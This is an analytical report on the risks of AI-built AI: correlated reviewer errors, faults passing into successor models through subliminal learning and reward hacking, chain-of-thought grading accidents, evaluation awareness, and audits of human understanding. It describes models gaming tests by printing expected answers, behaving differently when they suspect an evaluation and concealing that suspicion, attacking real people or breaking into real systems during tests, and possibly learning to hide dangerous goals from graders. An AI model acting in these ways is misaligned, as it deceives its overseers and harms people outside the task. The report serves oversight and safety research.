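The case for removing human reviewers altogether is that AI reviewers are improving quickly and there is already more code than people can read. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents supersede human inspection, accepts that an agent may silently approve a change when a human reviewer would admit to being unsure. It recommends requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to all agree before a change goes in. This gives more protection if the agents miss different bugs.

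### When reviewers miss the same bugs

Suppose a person and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same bugs, 40% escape and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, with a correlation of ρ between the misses,

share that escapes = 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

With a correlation of 0.5, 28% of bugs escape. If the two tended to miss different bugs, ρ would be negative and fewer than 16% would escape.

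Two reviewers with nothing in common can still tend to miss the same bugs, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all bugs are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer then catches 60% of bugs overall. If their misses were independent across all bugs, 16% would escape both reviewers, but if they are independent only within each group, 25% do. Even a person and an AI who each catch 60% should therefore expect to miss somewhat more than 16% between them.

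AI models have other reasons to make the same mistakes, such as similar training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

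An AI judge that shares a wrong belief with the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. It also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. If that continues, better AI reviewers will each miss fewer bugs, but a second reviewer will catch fewer of the bugs the first one missed than its own score suggests.

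Both studies used older models and multiple-choice questions, where every model may pick the same wrong option. In more recent work on code, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, asked agents built on ten models to search 20 software projects for bugs, without pointing them to any particular change. The best run found 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real bugs, and a manual check mostly agreed. All the agents tended to find the same types of bug, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input. This suggests that adding a person to an AI reviewer helps more than adding another AI. However, maintainers often learn of bugs from users or from running the software, so this isn't quite a comparison of human and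 AI reviewers.

Using a different model for the second review may help a little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Given how many each found alone, the two models would have found about 64% together if their misses had been independent, so they still tended to miss some of the same errors.

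Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was also small, and Claude inserted the errors on request. A model may recognise errors it makes on purpose more easily than those it makes by accident.

A second opinion can be useful even when its errors are correlated with the first. Engineers have long tried to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority answer wins. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) explains that this method assumes the versions fail independently. A well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson had already found that programs written separately by people often failed on the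 same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the idea with 48 programs written by various agents. Their failures clustered in a few recurring families of bugs, but voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures in the tests.

That method runs the programs it compares, so disagreements can show up in their results. A reviewer who only reads the code has no such check unless the lab supplies one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of AI code needs a specification written by people, because otherwise the reviewer may share the author's misunderstanding of the task. For the filter project, the specification might state that a restarted run must keep every setting from the original plan. An AI reviewer could then find the wrong default by comparing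 two files, without judging whether the value looked reasonable.

A lab can also measure how often its human and AI reviewers miss the same bugs. It could collect 100 past bugs and ask a person and an AI to review the changes that introduced them, without telling either what was wrong. If each catches 60, about 16 shared misses would mean that their misses are close to independent, while nearly 40 would mean that one of the reviews is nearly redundant. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build benchmarks from their own code in a similar way. Such a test can include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates how often the person and the AI miss the same ones.

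## Finding faults that pass unnoticed into the next model

A fault in a trained model is harder to remove than a bug in a script, because training spreads it across billions of numerical settings, called weights, and nobody can point to the ones responsible. By the time anyone notices the fault, the model may have written training data for its successor or graded the successor's work. In the filter project, the model that sorted the web pages gave high marks to programs that detected a test and printed the expected answer. Deleting the filter would not change the model that learned from those programs, or any later model trained with its help.

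### How one model shapes the next

Faults pass most directly into the next model through generated training data. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The new model learns to imitate those outputs, including any undesirable behavior in them.

Automated grading can make a bad habit more common with each generation of models. Suppose 2% of the programs that a model writes use the filter project's trick. A grader accepts all of these, since they pass their tests, but only half of the honest programs. Tricks then make up 3.9% of the accepted programs. If each new model writes tricks at the rate found in its training data, the share rises to 7.5% after a second round and 14% after a third. The ratio of tricks to honest programs doubles each time because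 the grader is twice as likely to accept a trick. If the grader accepted tricks less often than honest programs, the ratio would shrink and the fault would die out. Real training mixes in other data, so growth could be slower, but even a slight preference for tricks matters if the company keeps reusing the grader.

A training environment, meaning a task plus the software that scores attempts at it, can also contain a fault. Reinforcement learning trains a model in many environments and strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If a company reuses an environment with a loophole, each new model can learn to exploit it, even one that inherited nothing from the previous model. In March 2025, OpenAI described an agent that discovered two reward hacks during training, which affected nearly all of its environments. The team noticed both, and a second model that read the agent's reasoning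 and actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

Faults can also reach the next model through the tests used to judge it. If the faulty model writes these tests, they may count a printed answer as correct. Tests also lose value when developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking might only push a model towards hacks that are more likely to go unnoticed.

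None of this requires intent, but a misaligned model could also introduce a fault on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every bad example from the generated data may not be enough to keep a fault out of the next model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

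*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the design, which starts with a "teacher" model that has a known trait, such as a love of cats. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any answer that refers to the trait. A "student" model then trains on the remaining numbers. A second student trains on numbers from a model without the trait, which shows whether training on numbers has an effect by itself. Both students then answer neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the first student sometimes took on the teacher's preference.

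Their explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same model. A simplified version goes as follows. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a prompt *x*, let J_x describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's output differs from the student's by J_xΔ. One small training step of size η, taken to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, changes the student's weights by

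s = η Σ J_xᵀJ_xΔ, so that Δ · s = η Σ |J_xΔ|² ≥ 0.

The second expression measures how far the student moves in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. It is positive unless the trait has no effect on the teacher's numbers, and the prompts do not need to be about cats. A student that started with different weights has a different J_x, so the argument does not apply to it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. They used small open models that differ in known ways and trained thousands of students on number sequences. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

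| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Still, the 14% represents 774 runs, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. So a shared base is not strictly necessary, but the effect is much smaller without one. A company that updates an existing model should worry more about subliminal learning than one that trains the successor from scratch. Using a different base may protect less against traits passed through ordinary writing than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

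Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

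Tang and colleagues saw transfer after training all the weights, so LoRA is not the whole explanation, although their model was very small. The sensitivity to the prompt means that subliminal learning passes on faults less reliably. It also makes those faults harder to detect, because a tester who used a different system prompt from the one in training would have found very little.

Skills as well as preferences can pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

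Testing the student for the teacher's known fault can also fail, because the student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found. Disrupting the data doesn't reliably prevent the transfer either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another.

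### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Reward hacking is a more worrying trait for a model to inherit than a fondness for wolves, partly because training can reward a good result without showing how the model reached it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. It would have scored perfectly on every test with the coin in its usual place.

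A model trained on the filter project's data could likewise learn either to write correct programs or to do whatever scores well. The two habits produce different behaviour only where the scoring is inaccurate. A general habit of chasing scores would also affect the model's behaviour outside coding.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in training can lead to misbehaviour beyond the tasks where the model learned to cheat. Betley and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, had already found that training on a narrow task can produce a broadly misaligned model. Neither result means that every small hack spreads, but a company that finds its model printing the answers a test expects should check how that model behaves in other kinds of work, because repairing the environment will only help models that have yet to train in it.

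### Mistakes that reached released models

In the best-documented cases, a mistake in training exposed a model's chain of thought to the system that scored it. Developers generally try to avoid this because a model scored on its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text less useful to people who read it to catch misbehaviour.

Anthropic disclosed that an error had exposed the chain of thought to scoring in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two released models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was at least the second such accident, since a separate error had affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

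Redwood Research's account of the case does not explain how Anthropic found the error, but it does estimate how easily someone could have. It suggests that reading 100 random samples of what the scoring system received would probably have been enough, provided that the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of at least one appearing among 100 is

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998.

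The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. A reviewer who read 100 samples at random would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing the error, and would have needed to read at least 23,000 for a 90% chance. How the lab chooses the samples also matters. A commenter on Redwood's post quoted a passage saying that the larger error was confined to office tasks, computer use and some science environments, so a reviewer who read only coding samples would have missed it.

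OpenAI made a similar mistake. Models that graded some of its recent systems during reinforcement learning could see those systems' chains of thought. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI discovered this after building an automatic detector and running it over past training. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI then checked whether the mistake had done harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades. A standard score for how well monitors can use a model's reasoning stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

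Redwood's reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence and said that it removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern was a rare effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 in a million of all episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, the average score would hardly move. Over a very large training run, though, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance of this general kind of suppression at perhaps 3%. If it had happened, later models trained on these models' outputs could have inherited it, and their developers would have had no obvious reason to look for it.

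Neither case is known to have caused harm. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety claims at the time did not rely much on chains of thought. Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. More automation would make that arrangement riskier, because agents could build far more environments than the groups did.

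### What a clean test shows

A company would hope to catch an inherited fault when it tests the new model before release, but that depends on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, may behave differently during tests.

In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The result for Mythos 5.2 matters beyond its limited group of users because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

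Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it counts how often awareness of a test seemed to affect the model's choices, whereas AISI counted how often the model considered whether it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains Anthropic's method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more in 36% of transcripts, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

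cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the choices changed. The model might have behaved better, or worse, or differently in some way that has nothing to do with safety. This is a fair complaint, because the value of a clean result depends on it. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of 100 test scenarios, the chance that it passes them all is

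(1 − 0.1(1 − a))^100.

With no awareness, the chance that a faulty model passes is about 0.003%, so a clean result would be excellent evidence that the model is sound. At 43% awareness the chance is 0.3%. At 96% it is 67%, and a tester who had thought the model 10% likely to be faulty should lower that only to about 7%. This last case reads AISI's figure too pessimistically, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then behave as it always would. A developer therefore needs to know whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. One way to find out is to weaken the internal signal that corresponds to being tested, run the same scenarios again and compare the behaviour.

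Reading a model's reasoning is an increasingly poor way to tell whether it knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Opus 4.6's predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. Models can also do more thinking without writing it down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

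Test awareness can also make bad behaviour look less serious than it is. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

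Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in versions of this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they were better trained or more aware of being tested. A company that used such a result to choose which model should generate its next training data would be relying on its preferred explanation while the question was still unsettled.

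### Tracing a fault and repairing it

Tests of the finished model can mislead, so some of the checking has to happen earlier. Redwood proposes a simple way to check whether the model's reasoning text is exposed to the scoring system. The lab takes a random training episode, changes only the chain of thought, and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the scoring system has access to something it shouldn't. A lab could use the same method to check for other unwanted influences, for example by changing which model a piece of work is attributed to.

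A lab that records where its data came from can trace a fault once someone has found it. For each batch, the lab would note which version of which model wrote it, with what instructions, which model judged it, and which later models trained on it. Suppose the lab learns in December that a judge it has used since March favoured programs that recognised tests. The records might let it narrow the problem to three datasets and two models, instead of having to suspect everything it had trained since March.

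The records should also cover how the teacher itself was trained. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference at the beginning or at the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of the bias. Testing a teacher's behaviour therefore does not fully reveal what its students will learn. If the records are missing, the student's weights may provide some evidence of what it inherited. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified inherited traits from the changes that LoRA training had made, without access to the training data.

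There is little direct evidence about how much data records help, but old logs have proved useful in a related case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Because Anthropic had kept its logs, it could then search about 481 million transcripts, and it found no other incidents as serious.

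Another precaution is to use a grader unrelated to the model it grades. Models from the same family tend to make the same errors, and the experiments on subliminal learning give another reason not to use a grader with the same base model when its scores or corrections become training data. Favouritism is probably a smaller problem. Anthropic tested whether its models gave transcripts higher marks when told that Claude had written them. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the results, reports a measurable bias in Haiku 4.5 but a difference of less than 0.2 points out of 10 in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The test could not detect a grader that mistakes a trick for good work because it learned from the same data as the model it grades.

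Comparing the new model with an older one that people have used for a long time can reveal changes that no test was designed to find. In the filter project, the lab could give both models 1,000 programming problems and read the programs that differ most. If 2 of the old model's programs and 20 of the new model's just printed the expected answers, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The lab should also vary the conditions, for example by changing the expected answers after the model has written its program, just as moving the coin would have exposed the agent that ran right. The comparison will miss any fault that the older model already had.

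Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, help a lab find when a fault appeared. Suppose a 13-week run saved one copy a week and the final model has the fault. The lab tests the middle copy, then the middle copy of whichever half contains the change, and so on, until it finds the first faulty copy in at most four tests. If that is the copy from week 10, the lab can restart from week 9 and repeat four weeks of training instead of 13. This works only if the fault is detectable in a partly trained model and persists once it appears.

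The computing power needed for retraining rises quickly as a fault spreads to later models. Suppose each model needs four times as much computing power as the one before, and retraining the first faulty model takes 1 unit. If that model has passed the fault to a successor, retraining both takes 5 units, and retraining three generations takes 21. Prevention can take very little work by comparison. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed Anthropic's larger error in a few hours when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch such errors fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

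A company facing the larger cost will be tempted to train the faulty model further until the problem stops showing up. That may be enough for a fault that everyone can see and measure. But Redwood warns that general pressure to look good during training can hide a problem without removing it. A model repaired this way could be safe enough to release but still a poor choice to write data or grade work for its successor.

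## Keeping and testing human understanding

A search for an inherited fault starts with someone who knows the training process well enough to suspect one. People build that knowledge mostly by doing the work themselves, and agents now do much of that work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants, where computers had taken over the routine work and operators had to watch the controls and step in when something failed.

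Taking over from automation demands more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had little recent practice. An experienced operator could move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions. After months of only watching, the same person might overshoot, and then be unsure whether the next odd reading came from the fault or from the correction. Bainbridge also argued that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback and fades without use, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

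Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The final irony in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

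Researchers have an advantage over plant operators because a failed training run can usually wait a day while someone thinks. But a plant changes little from year to year, while agents can rewrite a lab's code every week, so researchers can lose their understanding of the code even if they remember everything they learned about it.

### How researchers lose touch with the work

People can lose understanding because they get less practice and because they stop seeing the raw material. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when AI delivers finished work, people no longer go through the intermediate steps where they would have justified an assumption or tested an awkward case. Someone who wrote the data filter by hand would have looked at hundreds of web pages and might have noticed the programs that recognised their own tests, but someone who receives a finished filter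 has no particular reason to look. Lin and colleagues add that when output is fluent, people stop checking once an answer sounds right, without testing it.

A team can lose its understanding of a system even when each member is competent. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, uses "cognitive debt" for the growing gap between a system's changes and its team's collective understanding of how and why it works. Staff turnover widens the gap. If nobody wrote down why a filter drops certain pages, an agent asked about it later can only guess from the code.

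People increasingly find out what agents did by asking other agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who sees no real choice but to have a second copy of the Astra model read the first one's output. Daniel Selsam, also at OpenAI, writes that his colleagues depend more and more on models "even to perceive the world". One risk is that the second copy shares the first one's misunderstanding. In addition, a person who can follow an explanation may not be able to produce it unaided, and a model's explanation is least trustworthy when the model itself is at fault.

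These accounts, like those of the programmers Storey cites who describe getting lost in their own projects, come from a few people who chose to speak. Selsam's is from a personal statement about AI risk. The accounts show that some people inside the process feel they are losing track of it, but not how common the feeling is or whether those people would do worse in an emergency.

### Programmers learning with and without AI

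The evidence about learning is better. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. One group also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

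The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. (The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) It scored lower at every level of programming experience. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an overseer of agents needs most, probably because the median person without AI encountered three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median person with AI encountered one.

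The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by their pattern of behavior.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
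| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are very small and the programmers chose their own pattern, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, those who copied the AI's code out by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, and the high scorers all tried to understand the code. The programmers who scored 39% and those who scored 86% produced their code in nearly the same way, so a record of who wrote the code would not have distinguished them, though a record of the questions they asked might have.

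Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, on a library they didn't need for their jobs. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers thought, because nobody lost a skill they already had. Goedecke also questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?* Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less effort from the user. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

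### Doctors who stopped using AI for a moment

Experts may also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, found only one study with direct evidence of this in medicine. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17 than before. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

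The study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Detection rates fell more steeply in centres where they started higher. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are susceptible, but centres that have an unusually good three months tend to drop back afterwards even without AI.

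Some evidence points in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better results when trainees later worked independently, though the study included only six doctors.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from working out why a training run failed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the general question remains open because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and the much larger datasets on AI use don't record what people learn. The figures that AI companies publish about their own agents are usage data with the same gap. The evidence suggests that AI can impair learning and might erode expertise, but nobody appears to have measured either in a frontier lab.

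### The comparison with compilers

Researchers may not need to understand the code that agents write for an experiment if they understand the experiment's design. Programmers already depend on machine instructions that a compiler generates and almost nobody inspects. Most of the profession lost the ability to write those instructions by hand and got on well without it. On this view, agents similarly let researchers work at a higher level of abstraction.

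Much of this is right. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing systems, and Lin and colleagues don't think overseers need to memorise it. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar worries less about unread AI code itself than about people having to catch an agent's rare failures after losing the activities that taught them how. It is reasonable to leave the code unread for a throwaway chart, or for a function with a complete specification and thorough tests.

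The comparison with compilers fails where the instructions are incomplete. A compiler receives an exact program, and the programming language's definition fixes what it means. An agent that receives a request such as "filter out badly written pages" has to decide what counts as badly written. The request doesn't contain that decision, so a researcher who ignores the agent's code has no record of it, whereas a programmer who ignores the compiler's output still has every decision in the source code.

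There is also more reason to trust a compiler than an agent's code. The same version of a compiler with the same settings normally gives the same result. Its use on millions of other programs has already exposed most of its faults, whereas the filter is new and only one lab uses it. Compilers also aren't trained with rewards for passing tests, which can teach agents reward hacking.

Someone who understands a system at a high level can also be confidently wrong about how it works. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case that an AI model wrote and they edited. In it, a team's software trains many versions of a model, combines three scores for each (accuracy, a regression test and a safety filter) and automatically passes the best version on to other teams. The team lead explains the design well, but when asked about a version whose run stopped early, he wrongly says that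 the software excludes it. The code instead fills in each missing score with the median of the completed runs.

Suppose software picks the best version of a model by averaging its scores on three tests, including accuracy and safety. Three versions complete the tests, scoring 84, 80 and 80; 80, 84 and 80; and 80, 80 and 84, so each averages 81.3. A fourth scores 86 on accuracy and then crashes. The software gives it 80 for the other two tests, for an average of 82, and passes it on as the best, although nobody has tested its safety. The team understood its own design but not how the code handled crashes, and that handling determined which model other people used.

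An overseer can skip some details, but which ones are safe to skip depends on what a mistake in them could affect. A compiler's user rarely has to judge this, but people overseeing agents do so constantly. To judge it soundly, they need to know the code fairly well.

### How much understanding is enough

Lin and colleagues propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least understanding of a task that a person needs to oversee it meaningfully. The person must be able to find errors in a plausible output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. All three abilities are necessary, so a researcher who can critique any chart but can't recognise when to halt a run is below the threshold.

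For each job, a company has to define the threshold by what a person must know, not by a number. For software, Lin and colleagues include the assumptions the code makes, the conditions that must always hold, and the ways the code can fail. They propose testing people without AI, for example by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. It is a bad sign if people now debug by handing the problem back to the AI. A person who can't meet the standard is mainly there to take the blame, so Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the work, narrowing the person's role, or moving responsibility to someone who can meet it.

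*Position* also claims that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because AI makes up for the missing knowledge until something unusual happens. This makes sense for a single emergency, which a person either can or can't diagnose. But across a lab with hundreds of people and many kinds of fault, the decline could well be gradual, and the paper reports no experiment on the point.

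To keep people above the threshold, Lin and colleagues suggest having them state their assumptions before they see the AI's answer and occasionally work through a problem without it. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", similarly suggest letting users choose whether and when to see an agent's output. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, compares such practices with the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Bainbridge had earlier proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical.

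A research lab could use old failures as its simulator. Once a month, a researcher might get a copy of a past experiment with one setting changed and have an afternoon to find the change without AI. Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so the exercise should teach general ways of searching rather than a list of answers. Bainbridge also warns that making the real system fail more often to keep people alert would teach them to distrust it, so it is better to keep the exercises separate from live work. Lin and colleagues warn that any such routine can become a formality if the company still rewards people only for speed.

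### How a comprehension audit works

Exercises like these test general skill, but a skilled researcher may still know nothing about the filter now in use. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a particular piece of work understand it, but no frontier lab has tried one.

Independent auditors would first spend time inside the company, learning its methods and following its projects. They would then choose a "contribution", a unit of work with a purpose, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may contain many pull requests. Auditors would pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing far more code while its reviewers comment less.

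The auditors read the code, plans and results before the team knows about the audit. They can then drop a contribution from the audit if there is good evidence that the team understands it or if the risk is low, unless they selected it at random. Otherwise, the team gets notice of a meeting, which is held too soon for its members to catch up on what they never learned. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

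The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles an oral thesis defence. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask follow-up questions, which matter because the fictional team lead gave good answers until the auditor asked about runs that stopped early. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Auditors expect three depths of understanding, shown here with questions they might ask about the filter.

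| Depth | What it covers | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions | Which settings does a run use after a restart? |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | How did you get the three-point gain, and did anything look odd? |
| Limited understanding | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Which weights make the model prefer this style? (The team need not know.) |

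The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A team fails if it has one critical gap in its understanding, or a pattern of gaps in an important area, but not for mistakes of scientific judgement. In a second fictional case, an engineer had rerun a test after an odd result and used a weak argument to dismiss the first run. The team passed, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer could say what had happened and admitted that the argument didn't hold. This keeps the grade focused on understanding, but it also lets a team pass an audit with a wrong result.

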